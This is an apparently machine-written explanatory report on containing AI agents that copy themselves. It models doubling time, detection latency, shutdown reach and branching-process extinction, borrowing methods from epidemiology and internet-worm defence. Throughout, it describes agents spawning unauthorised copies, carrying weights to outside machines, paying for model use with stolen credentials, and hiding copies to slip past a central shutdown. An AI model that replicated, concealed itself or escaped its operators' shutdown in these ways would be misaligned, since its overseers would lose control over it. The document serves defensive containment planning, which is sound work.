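# Replication doubling time and detection latency in containing AI agents that copy themselves

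## Copying agents and the time it takes to stop them

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal in repeated steps. A language model proposes an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. Many agents can start other agents, and some can start copies of themselves. If those copies can do the same, their number can grow exponentially, like bacteria or internet worms (programs that spread from machine to machine on their own). The people in charge still notice problems and make decisions at their usual pace, so whether they can stop every copy depends on how quickly they act compared with how quickly the agents multiply.

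Suppose a software company runs a coding agent on its own platform. Partway through a long task, the agent starts a second instance of itself that nobody asked for, and both instances can start more. The engineer on call has only one way to stop them, a command that stops everything in one cluster of machines. The cluster has room for 64 instances. If the engineer runs the command when there are five, all of them stop. If the cluster fills up first and the next instance starts on a rented server somewhere else, the command stops 64 instances but leaves one running that can start more.

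Here, a *copy* is a running instance of an agent that another instance started and that can itself start more. A helper that cannot start other instances is not a copy, because it adds only one to the number of running instances. A *lineage* is one first agent and all the copies descended from it.

### What an agent consists of

Stopping an agent means taking away something it needs in order to run, so it helps to know the parts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the software that runs the cycle: it turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the outcomes back. The scaffold gives the model its tools, memory and other services. That division suits people who build agents. People who have to stop one need a slightly different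 list, because some of what an agent depends on lies outside its own software:

- *Model weights*, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model outputs. They are usually by far the largest part. The weights of GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, take up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.
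- *The program that runs the model*, which means the harness and scaffold plus the software that loads the weights onto processors.
- *Instructions and memory*, mostly text: the agent's role, its task, its notes from earlier work. These files are often small enough to upload in about a second.
- *Credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that let the program use an account or a service.
- *Compute*, the processors and memory that all this runs on, which somebody owns and somebody pays for.

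Operators usually switch an agent off by killing its program, revoking a credential or cutting its compute. If many copies depend on the same credential or machine, removing it stops them all at once, but if each copy has its own, an operator has to stop them one by one.

"The program" is a simplification, because several programs fill that role in a deployed system. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt agents, identifies them as an orchestrator that drives the model, connectors through which the model calls tools, and the services that carry out those calls. Stopping the orchestrator does not necessarily cancel a job that a service has already accepted.

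What counts as one agent is also open to argument. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with liability for what agents do, allows that a thing with a coherent set of goals may include shared memory, context or a swarm of subagents as well as weights. It also allows that copies of the same weights may be entirely separate agents if each one's goals concern only itself. A court may have to settle that question, but for containment the practical unit is the running instance, because each one has to be stopped even if they all share the same goals. Reid and colleagues also treat a running instance as an agent in its own right, with its own context.

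### Three kinds of copying, and who can stop each

The most ordinary kind of copy is a permitted subagent on the operator's own machines. Commercial coding agents already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel, though a worker counts as a copy only if it can start others. The operator controls the compute and the credentials, so it has the means to shut the agents down. Reid and colleagues call this position "unilateral reach", meaning that one organisation governs every agent in the system. Even so, they describe a failure in which someone terminates a supervising agent and the subagents it launched keep running, invisible and ungoverned. The operator can stop them only if its stop command includes them.

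An agent can also copy only its files (program, instructions and memory) to another machine and start the copy there, while the copy calls a model hosted by a company, so the model's weights are never copied. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that the AI company Anthropic calls such an agent an API-based replicator and has warned that it could use stolen credentials to pay for its model use. (An API is the interface through which programs call a hosted model.) The original operator may have no way to stop the copies, but the model's provider can block the account or key, and the company that rents out the server can shut the server down. How well either measure works depends on what the copies share. If they all use one key, revoking it stops them all. If each copy has its own account, the provider first has to work out which accounts belong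 to the copies, and a copy that can call a second provider's model can keep running if the first blocks it.

Anthropic calls an agent that copies its model's weights to new machines a weight-based replicator. Tom's Hardware describes this kind of agent as spreading the weights alongside the software needed to run them. Models have copied weights to other machines in tests, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a copy which carries its weights has no external dependencies once the transfer is complete. Neither the model's developer nor the first operator can switch off such a copy remotely, so it can keep running after a central shutdown. Whoever controls the copy's machine or network connection can stop it, but may not know it is there.

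It is hard for an agent to run independently of an operator. The RepliBench tests, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), are built around four things an agent must do: obtain resources, get the model's weights out, install them on compute, and persist there for a long period. A subagent doesn't have to do any of these, because its operator supplies the resources and keeps the machines running.

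*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) and *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) both define self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, with its weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure, defines it more broadly to include any further agent that an agent creates, even a subagent with a different function. The narrow definition leaves out too much for questions of timing, because a lineage of subagents can outgrow its operator's ability to shut it down even if no weights leave the operator's systems. One lineage can also include both kinds of replication, as the coding agent's did when 64 instances filled the cluster and another started on a rented server.

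Who should be able to stop an agent is partly a legal question. *The Law of Stop* argues that instructions and training alone cannot reliably enforce anyone's authority to stop an agent, but that the law can determine where it must be possible to interrupt one and who must provide the means. For copied agent files, this would mean legal duties for model providers and hosting companies, which can act but may have no connection with the first operator.

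### Doubling time, response window and reach

*Doubling time* (D) is the time in which the number of copies doubles. The *growth rate* (r) is the number of new copies per existing copy per unit of time, and the two are tied together by r = ln 2 / D, where ln 2 is about 0.69. They are easy to confuse. Suppose each copy starts one more per hour on average, at no fixed moment. The number then doubles about every 42 minutes, not every hour, because copies that appear early in the hour begin starting others before it ends. (If every copy waited exactly an hour before starting its next one, D would be an hour after all.)

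D depends heavily on what has to be copied. A platform can start a subagent in seconds. Copying an agent's files also takes seconds, but something still has to set up a server to run them. Sending a terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, and the model then has to be set up at its destination.

Defenders face two delays. *Detection latency* is the time from the first unauthorised copy until a monitor or person recognises it. *Response latency* is the time from that recognition until the shutdown takes effect. Their sum is the *response window* (T), which is the time defenders take rather than the time they have available, and the lineage grows throughout it.

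Where an agent has permission to start subagents, only copies beyond that permission are unauthorised. If the permission covers ten, the first unauthorised copy is the eleventh, and T begins with twelve instances already running, including the original agent. Someone has to set the permission in advance because agents replicate at machine speed, which, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes, leaves no time to decide at each replication. The paper's remedy includes a register that lists every new agent as a child entry of the agent that created it. Any running agent without an entry is then unauthorised by definition, so a monitor can check for unauthorised copies by comparing the running agents with the register.

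*Shutdown reach* (K) is the largest number of copies that one shutdown action can stop. For the engineer's command, K is 64. Each action has its own K, even within one company. The same company might also be able to revoke the key that every instance uses to call its model, which could have a much larger K but interrupt much more work. Even an action with a large K cannot stop copies in places it does not reach.

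### What happens inside the response window

Between the first unauthorised copy and the end of the last one, six things have to happen.

1. *A signal exists.* The copying leaves some trace, such as a new process, an unfamiliar login or a rise in spending. Copied weights should be conspicuous: Anthropic's researchers expect multi-gigabyte transfers and traffic between machines that do not ordinarily communicate, TechRadar reports. An extra subagent on a platform full of subagents may look exactly like normal work.
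2. *An alert fires.* Some rule has to match the trace. Systems that collect logs in batches add a delay here, and if no rule fits, the trace waits until a person happens to look.
3. *Someone assesses the alert.* The assessor has to establish what started what, and Reid and colleagues point out that the necessary information often lies scattered across the contexts of several agents. They also describe how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until review becomes a reflex. Growth makes this worse. A collection of agents that grows by replication can multiply escalations faster than the responsible person can review them, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, so the assessment may take longer the more copies there are.
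4. *Someone decides.* A shutdown also stops legitimate work, and the person who understands the alert may not have the authority to order one. Finding the person who does takes time.
5. *The action runs.* The engineer enters the command, or the provider revokes the key.
6. *The last copy stops.* This can come noticeably later. Some services go on accepting a login session for a while after its key has gone. A command that stops instances one at a time gives the remaining ones a chance to start replacements.

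The type of alert determines where detection ends and response begins. A rule that specifically identifies an unregistered copy counts as recognition as soon as it fires, but after a vague warning about high processor use, recognition has to wait for the assessment. Two companies could therefore report different detection latencies for identical events, though T would be the same for both because it covers the whole period. Automation can shorten the middle of the sequence to seconds by letting a rule trigger the shutdown directly, but a mistaken rule would then shut things down just as quickly.

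### When one shutdown is enough

For one shutdown to catch every copy, the lineage must have no more than K running members when the shutdown takes effect, and all of them must be somewhere it applies. Operators can try to shorten T, lengthen D or raise K, and they can try to keep copies from starting where the shutdown doesn't apply.

These conditions apply regardless of why the copying began, even if a person released the agent on purpose. Air and colleagues separate propensity, whether an AI system seeks to replicate, from capability, whether it can succeed if it tries. A system can have one without the other. Their experiments measured only capability, since they told the agent to make the copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a scenario that comes closer to testing propensity. The agent has to balance the load on a service while an automated process periodically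 scales services down, and the researchers look at whether it replicates.

An estimate of how likely copying is has to distinguish these cases. The distinction mostly doesn't matter to the engineer on call, because T starts with the first unauthorised copy, whatever led to it. The main exception is an agent that conceals its copies, which would lengthen the detection latency and leave more copies to stop.

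## How many copies exist when the response takes effect

In the coding agent's case, two instances are running when the response window opens, the original agent and an unrequested copy. If the number doubles every 42 minutes, it reaches 64 after five doublings, which fills the cluster. The engineer's command therefore has to take effect within about three and a half hours of the first copy.

The same calculation works for any lineage. If N members are running, they add rN new ones per unit of time, so the lineage grows faster the larger it gets. Starting from N₀ members, the number after a time T is N₀ · e^(rT). Because r = ln 2 / D, this is the same as

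N(T) = N₀ · 2^(T/D)

The exponent T/D is the number of doublings that fit into the response window. One shutdown can catch everything only if N(T) is no larger than K. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns that into a deadline:

T ≤ D · log₂(K/N₀)

Here log₂(K/N₀) is the number of times the lineage can double before it grows too large for the shutdown to contain. If the agent had permission for ten subagents, so that twelve instances are running when T begins (N₀ = 12), the cluster fills after 2.4 doublings, and the engineer has 100 minutes instead of three and a half hours.

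Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, arrive at the same exponential curve from a more detailed starting point. They count running agents that can help to start others, so a copied file or a newly acquired machine adds nothing until an agent is active there. In their simplest model, each agent makes attempts that last a time τ on average. An attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ new agents on average, and in the same interval a fraction μ of the existing agents drops out. The net growth rate is then

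r = (κq − μ)/τ

D therefore depends on how often attempts fail and how many copies drop out, as well as on how long each attempt takes. Suppose an attempt takes 45 minutes and a success adds one copy. If every attempt succeeds and no copies drop out, D is 31 minutes. If half the attempts fail, D is 62 minutes. If a fifth of the copies also drop out every 45 minutes, D is 104 minutes.

The formula holds only if D is constant, and D may change. In a second version of the model, agents work together on each attempt, and the chance of success rises with the number of agents. D then shortens as the lineage grows, so a forecast that uses the D of a small group underestimates the number of copies.

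### Nine illustrative cases

The table gives the number of copies descended from a single first copy, including that copy (N₀ = 1). If the original agent is also still copying itself, N₀ is 2 and every entry doubles.

| Doubling time (D) | T = 1 hour | T = 1 day | T = 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 2.5 | 4.3 billion | 2 × 10^96 |
| 12 hours | 1.06 | 4 | 1 million |
| 3 days | 1.01 | 1.3 | 10 |

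All these values are illustrative. Air and colleagues report 30 to 60 minutes per replication in their experiments and compare this with a median detection time of 10 days in companies, a figure from the security firm Mandiant. Three days represents slow hardware, because Anthropic says that parts of the process could take days on low-powered devices, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Twelve hours is an intermediate value.

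The fractions are averages over many lineages. An entry of 1.06 means that in most cases no second copy exists yet.

In the last column, a ten-day response leaves ten copies if D is 3 days, a million if D is 12 hours, and a number with 97 digits if D is 45 minutes. So nobody can call a response time fast or slow without some idea of D. A one-day response is fast enough if D is 12 hours or 3 days, but far too slow if D is 45 minutes.

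If a shutdown can reach at most 1,000 copies, the deadline comes after about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. That is 7.5 hours if the doubling time D is 45 minutes, 5 days if it is 12 hours, and 30 days if it is 3 days. A team that checks its alerts only during working hours could miss a 7.5-hour deadline overnight. With a 30-day deadline, the team could take two weeks to notice the copying and another two to decide how to respond.

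### What extra reach and extra speed are worth

Raising K helps less than it seems to. Building a shutdown that can reach a million copies instead of 1,000 might take years, but it allows only ten more doublings. At a doubling time of 45 minutes, the deadline moves from 7.5 hours to 15.

Halving T or doubling D halves the number of doublings, which reduces the growth factor N/N₀ to its square root. For a lineage that began with one copy, this factor equals the final number of copies. In the table's case with a doubling time of 12 hours and a response after ten days, responding after five days instead would leave 1,024 copies rather than about a million. A shutdown that reaches 1,000 copies would still miss 24, but a slightly faster response would let it reach them all.

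The deadline is also proportional to D, so if copying becomes ten times faster, the response must be ten times faster too. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), found nearly the same relationship in simulations of defences against internet worms. To keep a worm to a tenth of the vulnerable machines, defenders had to react within 18 minutes if each infected machine probed 100 others per second, and within 2 minutes if it probed 1,000.

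Two measures can avoid this problem. One is an action that affects more copies as the lineage grows, such as revoking a key that every copy needs. The other is a cap on the total number of new copies per hour, which makes growth linear instead of exponential.

Only the total T enters the formula, so an hour saved in detection has the same effect as an hour saved in response. The number of copies at recognition can be misleading, though, because half of the copies that the shutdown must stop will start within the last doubling time before it takes effect. Suppose K is 1,000, D is 45 minutes and the team needs 90 minutes from recognition to shutdown. The number of copies quadruples in those 90 minutes. If 300 copies are running at recognition, well below K, then 1,200 will be running when the shutdown takes effect, which is more than K.

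### Why an average response window misleads

T varies from one incident to the next, and its average is a poor predictor of how many copies to expect. Suppose the response takes effect after one doubling in half of all cases, with 2 copies running, and after nine doublings in the other half, with 512. The average number of copies is then 257, about eight times the 32 that would be running after the average window of five doublings. If K is 100, a plan based on the average window would seem safe but would fail in half of all cases.

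This happens because each further doubling adds more copies than all the earlier ones together, so a long delay adds far more copies than a short one avoids. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The slow cases are therefore the ones worth improving. If the team takes one doubling off its fast cases, the average window falls from 5 doublings to 4.5 and the average number of copies falls from 257 to 256.5. Taking one doubling off the slow cases instead also reduces the average window to 4.5, but it reduces the average number of copies to 129.

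Real delays do not come in two sizes. A simple way to model a continuous spread is to suppose that the response has the same chance of taking effect in every hour, however long the copies have been running. T then follows an exponential distribution with some rate d, and its average is 1/d. The probability density of a response at time t is d · e^(−dt), and by then one first copy has become e^(rt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible times gives the mean population:

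mean N = ∫₀^∞ d · e^(−dt) · e^(rt) dt = d ∫₀^∞ e^(−(d−r)t) dt = d/(d − r)

This holds only when r is smaller than d. Otherwise the number of copies grows at least as fast as long delays become rare, so the integral diverges and the mean is infinite.

The mean number of copies is finite only if the average response window is shorter than D/ln 2, where D is the doubling time, or about 1.44 doubling times. For a doubling time of 12 hours, the limit is 17.3 hours. An average window of 12 hours gives a mean of 3.3 copies. At 16 hours the mean is 13, at 17 hours it is 55, and at 18 hours it is infinite. An operator whose average response window lengthens from 16 hours to 18 would probably not notice any change in most incidents.

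When the mean is infinite, the average number of copies never settles as more incidents are included, because sooner or later one incident has more copies than all the earlier ones combined. Each incident still involves a finite number of copies. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that, for distributions of this kind, the mean of any finite sample is finite but is of little or no use for predicting the mean of the next sample. A company that averages the number of copies over its past incidents could therefore be badly wrong about future ones, even if its records are honest and complete. The typical incident is still small. When r equals d, half of all incidents end with two copies or fewer.

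The same article describes the general mechanism, which it credits to Reed and Hughes. Groups grow exponentially, each has a constant chance per unit of time of dying out, and the sizes at the end follow a power law. For copies, the probability that more than n are running when the response takes effect is

P(N > n) = n^(−d/r)

Putting K in place of n gives the probability that one shutdown falls short. With a doubling time of 12 hours and K = 1,000, this probability is about 0.06% when the average window is 16 hours and 0.13% when it is 18 hours, even though the mean number of copies rises from 13 to infinity. If the average window is 10 days, the probability is 61%. Someone choosing K should use this probability. The mean matters more to whoever has to pay for the damage, since the rare huge case may cost more than all the others combined.

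This result holds even if the delays are not exactly exponential. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19 Cases* (2020) applies the same mechanism to American counties, where outbreaks had been growing for different lengths of time, and shows that very long times need only become rare at an exponential rate. If long delays are more common than that, the mean number of copies is infinite however slowly the copies multiply.

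The tail of the delay distribution could also be thinner, because a large lineage leaves more traces than a small one and the chance of a response per hour may therefore rise as the copies multiply. Crawley and Tanaka hold the corresponding loss rate constant but suggest letting it depend on population size for this reason. A guaranteed maximum delay is better still, because it limits the number of copies however the shorter delays are distributed. If every machine shuts down after three days whatever happens, a lineage that starts with one copy and doubles every 12 hours can't exceed 64 copies.

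Growth varies, and so does delay. In 100 simulations of a worm modelled on Code-Red, which spread across the internet in 2001, Moore and colleagues found that the worm had infected an average of 55% of the vulnerable machines after four hours. In 95 of the 100 runs, it had infected no more than 80% by then. The runs differed only because of chance in how the worm found its first targets. Moore and colleagues concluded that a defence designed for the average case would fail regularly, and they used the 95th percentile in the rest of their work. Using the 95th percentile makes sense for T too.

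### When the machines run out

The table's entry for ten days at a doubling time of 45 minutes is impossible, because 320 doublings would produce 2 × 10^96 copies, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The entry of 4.3 billion after one day isn't believable either, at least for copies that each need a powerful graphics processor.

Projections that assume unlimited growth can go wrong much sooner than that. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulator from Palisade Research, where Air and colleagues did their experiments. The simulator extrapolates from the measured copying times and success rates and projects 13,000 copies within twelve hours, which implies a doubling time of about 53 minutes. But it assumes an unlimited supply of target machines, and the researchers call the result an upper limit, not a realistic baseline.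 In their paper, they say only a small fraction of the servers reachable over the internet have suitable processors. They think finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

Let M be the number of usable machines, with room for one copy on each. (Ecologists usually write K for such a ceiling, but here K is the shutdown reach.) If copies pick machines at random, a fraction N/M of their attempts hits a machine that already has a copy, and only the rest can add to the lineage. The growth equation becomes

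dN/dt = rN(1 − N/M)

and its solution is the logistic curve:

N(t) = M / (1 + (M/N₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/D))

While N is small compared with M, the bracketed term in the growth equation is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As the machines fill up, growth slows towards zero. Epidemiologists use this curve for infections that spread through random contact, and Moore and colleagues used it for worms, with vulnerable computers in place of people.

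Here is how the two curves compare for one first copy and 10,000 usable machines:

| Doubling times elapsed | Without a ceiling | With 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 4,503 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 8,676 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 9,906 |

Exponential growth would fill the 10,000 machines after 13.3 doublings. That takes 10 hours at a doubling time of 45 minutes, just under a week at 12 hours, and 40 days at 3 days. If the copies pick targets at random, the pool is only half full by then and takes about three more doubling times to reach 90%. Copies that kept a shared list of free machines would waste fewer attempts and stay closer to the exponential curve until the pool was full.

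A ceiling of this size barely helps containment. With K = 1,000, the lineage outgrows the shutdown after 10.1 doubling times instead of 10.0. By the time the shortage of machines noticeably slows growth, there are several times as many copies as one shutdown can stop. Someone who watches only the number of copies would see the curve flatten and might conclude that the response was working, when the lineage had run out of machines and containment had failed hours or days earlier.

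Copying can also resume in a full pool after a partial shutdown. If the defenders now use their shutdown to stop 1,000 of the 10,000 copies, they free 1,000 machines. Unless someone secures those machines, the remaining copies retake nine-tenths of them within about three and a half doubling times.

The ceiling makes the mean finite, since the population can't exceed M. But when growth outpaces the response, the size of the pool largely determines the mean. If r is twice d and copies spread exponentially until they fill the pool, the mean is about 200 copies with 10,000 machines and about 2,000 with a million.

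M is also hard to estimate because it depends on what a copy needs. The larger model in Air and colleagues' experiments needed two high-end processors, while two smaller ones ran on a single older processor, so more machines could hold them. The Korea Times reports that in Anthropic's experiments an agent could combine the computing power of several cheap devices to run a model. That makes much more hardware usable, but each copy then takes up several devices, and slow devices lengthen D. A lineage on household devices might have a very high M but take months to get near it. For copies that use a hosted model, the limit may be an account's quota or the money available, even if there are machines to spare.

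A ceiling contains a lineage only if it is no higher than K and the shutdown reaches every machine the lineage can run on. One shutdown is then enough, however late it comes, because the lineage can never grow past K. The engineer's cluster imposed such a ceiling until an instance started on a rented server.

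## Chance, early detection and the threshold for growth

A lineage of a thousand copies grows fairly steadily, but a lineage of one can end because a machine restarts. Copies stop for many reasons other than a shutdown, such as an expired credential or an administrator deleting a process they don't recognise. The smooth growth curve leaves out these events, so it can't show how often a lineage dies out while it is still small.

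A branching process models each copy separately. In its simplest form, every copy starts new copies at random moments at an average rate r, and stops at random at an average rate d. (Here d applies to each copy, whereas in the previous section it was the rate at which a response ended a whole lineage.) A copy runs for an average time of 1/d, so it starts an average of r/d others. This average is the *reproduction number*, R. The average population grows at the rate r − d, so removals lengthen the doubling time from ln 2/r to ln 2/(r − d). In this section, D always means the doubling time without removals.

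### Why some lineages die out

Let x be the probability that a lineage with one copy eventually dies out. The copy may stop before it starts another, which has probability d/(r + d). Otherwise two copies are running, and the descendants of both must die out, which has probability x². So

x = d/(r + d) + (r/(r + d)) · x²

This equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = d/r. If R is 1 or less, d/r is at least 1, so the lineage is certain to die out. If R is above 1, the smaller solution applies, and a lineage that starts with one copy still dies out with probability d/r, or 1/R. Geritz, in lecture notes for the University of Helsinki, gives the probability that a lineage starting with n copies dies out as (d/r)^n. With R = 2, half of lineages that start with one copy die out, but only 3% of those that start with five do.

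A run of lineages that died out is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1. If R is 1.1, each new lineage has a 91% chance of dying out, and ten in a row have a 39% chance of all dying out. An operator could see ten failures and conclude that copies can't sustain themselves, when on average one lineage in eleven would keep growing.

Even when R is below 1, a lineage can take a long time to die out. *Estimating the distribution of time to extinction of infectious diseases* (Aliee, Rock and Keeling, 2020) found that the average time is proportional to 1/(d − r) and grows with the logarithm of the starting number. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and each lasts ten hours on average. With R = 0.5, the last copy stops after about six days on average, and the lineage starts another 1,000 copies in the meantime. With R = 0.9, it takes about 22 days and the lineage starts another 9,000. The distribution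 has a long right tail, so with R = 0.9 the last copy is still running after a month in one case in twenty.

When a shutdown has limited reach, whether a lineage ever exceeds K copies matters more than whether it lasts forever. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) makes this distinction for epidemics and shows that the two probabilities often agree but can differ. They differ when K is small. With K = 10 and R = 0.9, no lineage lasts forever, but 5% of those that start with one copy exceed ten copies at some point. With R = 1.1, 9% last forever and 14% exceed ten copies.

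Lineages that survive tend to have started fast. *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this by dividing the average size by the probability of survival. If R is 1.25, only a fifth of lineages survive, so the survivors end up about five times as large as the smooth curve predicts, a head start of more than two doublings. For the same reason, a growth rate estimated from the first few hours of a surviving lineage is probably too high.

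These probabilities assume that all copies have the same prospects. But most copies might land on machines where they can do little, while a few land in a large cluster and start dozens more. In the simulations of uneven spread in *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus*, over 70% of outbreaks died out with a reproduction number of 2.12, whereas the formula 1/R gives 47%. Uneven spread makes survival rarer, so the surviving lineages must be larger to produce the same average.

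The rates may also vary over the day. Kendall (1948), in *On the Generalized "Birth-and-Death" Process*, studied rates that rise and fall periodically, as they might with the seasons. Suppose each copy makes 0.05 new copies per hour around the clock, and staff remove copies at a rate of 0.12 per hour during an eight-hour working day. R is about 0.4 while they work, so they see the population shrink every day. But the removal rate averaged over 24 hours is only 0.04 per hour, which is below the copying rate, so the lineage grows by about 27% a day.

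Estimating R requires knowing how many attempts a copy has time to make before it stops, as well as the success rate from a copying test. If half of all attempts succeed, R is 0.5 when a copy has time for one attempt and 5 when it has time for ten. Limiting how many machines a copy can probe can therefore push R below 1. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about unsafe behaviour that spreads between agents that are already running. In its 20 test scenarios, agents carried out a prohibited action in 40–95% of runs after inheriting another agent's unsafe work, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. The paper still treats R as something to measure in each deployment, because R also depends on how many other agents an affected agent reaches and how soon someone stops it.

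### Copies that expose the lineage

The more copies there are, the more chances a monitor has to notice one. Suppose each copy makes new copies at a rate r and exposes the whole lineage at a rate h, and no copies stop before that happens. With N copies running, new copies appear at a rate rN and detections occur at a rate hN. N cancels out, so for any number of copies, the next event is a new copy with probability r/(r + h) and a detection with probability h/(r + h). An average of r/h new copies appear before the first detection.

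If D is 12 hours, r is about 0.058 per hour. With h = 0.005 per hour, a copy that never started another would stay hidden for 200 hours on average, but a growing lineage stays hidden for only about 44 hours. By then it has between 12 and 13 copies on average, including the first. If the response latency L is 24 hours, the population grows by a further factor of 2^(L/D) = 4, to about 50 copies, before the shutdown takes effect.

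Lineages again vary widely around the average. About half have nine copies or fewer at detection, but one in twenty has more than 36, which means more than about 150 by the time of the response. A shutdown with a reach of 64 would cover the average of 50 but fall short for 26% of lineages.

Still, a large lineage is much less likely to stay hidden than a small one, so the mean number of copies is finite for any growth rate. That was not true in the previous section, where the chance of a response was constant.

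Doubling h to 0.01, which makes copies twice as visible, brings detection forward by about 11 hours and reduces the average number of copies at the time of the response from 50 to 27. Responding 12 hours sooner, by cutting L, has about the same effect in this case, reducing the average to 25.

But good detection can't make up for a slow response when agents copy themselves quickly. With D = 45 minutes and h unchanged, the average lineage has about 186 copies when someone detects it, less than six hours after the first copy. A response 24 hours later would come after another 32 doublings. To keep the average below 1,000 copies, the shutdown would have to take effect within 1 hour and 49 minutes of detection.

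Trapman and Bootsma (2008), in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*, studied the more general case in which infected individuals can also recover before anyone detects the outbreak. They proved that the number infectious at first detection follows a geometric distribution, however the lengths of infectious periods vary. This distribution has only one parameter, so counts at detection alone can't separate the rates of infection, detection and recovery. Similarly, a company that records only how many copies it found in each incident can't tell whether twelve copies reflect fast copying with good monitoring or slow copying with poor monitoring. Knowing the time since the first copy would help distinguish these cases.

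A trace may also go unseen for a time. Czuppon and colleagues included this delay when they estimated the size of the coronavirus's Alpha variant cluster at the time British laboratories first sampled it. They assumed that testing found a quarter of infections and that laboratories sequenced 4.2% of the samples, so roughly one infection in 95 could reveal the variant. They also assumed an average of seven days between infection and sampling, during which the cluster kept growing. A monitor that reads a log only once a day adds a similar delay.

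Some copies may still be starting up when the agent is detected. *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2026) counts three groups of infected people at the mean detection time: those not yet infectious, those infectious without symptoms, and those infectious with symptoms. Responders to a copying agent would similarly have to look for unfinished transfers as well as running copies, because a transfer that finishes after they shut down the running copies can restart the lineage.

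The weakest assumption here is that each copy has an independent chance of exposing the lineage, because identical copies leave similar traces. If no monitoring rule matches those traces, h is close to zero for every copy, and a thousand copies may be no easier to detect than one.

### A response team with fixed capacity

So far, removal has kept pace with the population, since twice as many copies meant twice as many removals per hour. Automatic expiry works like this, but a team that investigates copies one at a time doesn't. If the team can remove m copies an hour, the population changes at the rate

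dN/dt = rN − m

Copies multiply faster than the team can remove them once N exceeds m/r. With D = 45 minutes and m = 10, that threshold is about 11 copies, which a lineage starting with one copy reaches in about two and a half hours. On the smooth curve, a team that starts work when nine copies are running removes them all in just under two hours. If it starts when 13 are running, about 46 copies are running three hours later.

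As with shutdown reach, doubling the team's capacity gives it only one more doubling time, here 45 minutes. If D is 12 hours instead, the original team can handle 173 copies and has almost four days before the lineage reaches that number.

If spawnings and removals happen at random, the threshold no longer fully determines whether the team succeeds. The probability that the team clears n copies equals the probability that a Poisson variable with mean m/r is at least n. A team that starts with nine copies running still fails a quarter of the time, and one that starts with 13 succeeds 29% of the time. For a 98% chance of success, the team has to start while there are no more than five copies, about an hour and three-quarters after the first.

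*Low case numbers enable long-term stable pandemic control without lockdowns* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2020) found a similar tipping point in a model of COVID-19 with limited capacity to test people and trace their contacts. While cases stayed within that capacity, the outbreak remained stable with contacts at up to 61% of their pre-pandemic level. Once cases exceeded it, contacts had to fall below 42% to regain control. Growth also became faster than exponential without any change in people's behaviour, because tracers missed a growing share of infections.

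A response team might not notice that it has passed its limit. *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* (2020) points out that the acceleration past this limit is difficult to observe, because overwhelmed testing no longer reflects the true number of infections. A team that removes ten copies an hour will record ten removals an hour whether 20 copies are running or 2,000. Its records would look like steady progress, so it needs a separate estimate of how many copies remain.

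### A steady inflow of new lineages

Copies can be present all the time even if every lineage dies out, because new lineages may keep appearing. Perhaps the same fault makes one agent after another start unauthorised copies. If i new lineages appear per unit of time, each with one copy, then the average population settles where arrivals and spawnings balance removals:

i + rN = dN, so N = i/(d − r)

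Suppose two new lineages appear each day and each copy lasts 12 hours on average. The average number of copies running is two if R = 0.5, ten if R = 0.9 and 100 if R = 0.99. Without new arrivals, even the population of 100 would disappear, though an operator who saw it holding steady might think it could sustain itself.

*Parameter estimation for a hidden linear birth and death process with immigration* (Bouzalmat, de Saporta and Manou-Abi, 2023) uses this process to model typhoid fever in Mayotte, where people catch the disease from one another and from contaminated food or water. In the example with R = 0.9, the paper's formula for the long-run distribution gives a standard deviation about as large as the mean of ten, and the system is free of copies only 8% of the time.

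Halving the inflow halves the standing population at any R below 1. Lowering R has the greatest effect near the threshold. If the average lifetime of a copy stays the same, lowering R from 0.99 to 0.9 removes nine-tenths of the standing population, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.41 removes only about 15%.

Inflow is more dangerous when removal capacity is fixed, since a burst of arrivals can push the population above what that capacity can control. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (2020) simulated 4,000 hidden infections arriving from outside, 92% of them within a week. Tracers with enough capacity contained the outbreak, but with less capacity the same burst started uncontrolled growth. Several smaller bursts could have the same effect if cases from one were still high when the next arrived. A response team therefore needs more capacity than it uses in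 an ordinary week.

### When larger populations copy more successfully

When removal capacity is fixed, larger populations are harder to stop because each copy is less likely to be caught. Large populations may also become better at copying. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes a simple case in which spread depends on population size, although what spreads is harmful messages between existing trading agents. R is the number of agents a message reaches multiplied by the chance that it succeeds with each. On a forum where every agent reads every post, the number reached grows with the population. Even the most resistant model tested passes the threshold for growth once there are more than ten agents.

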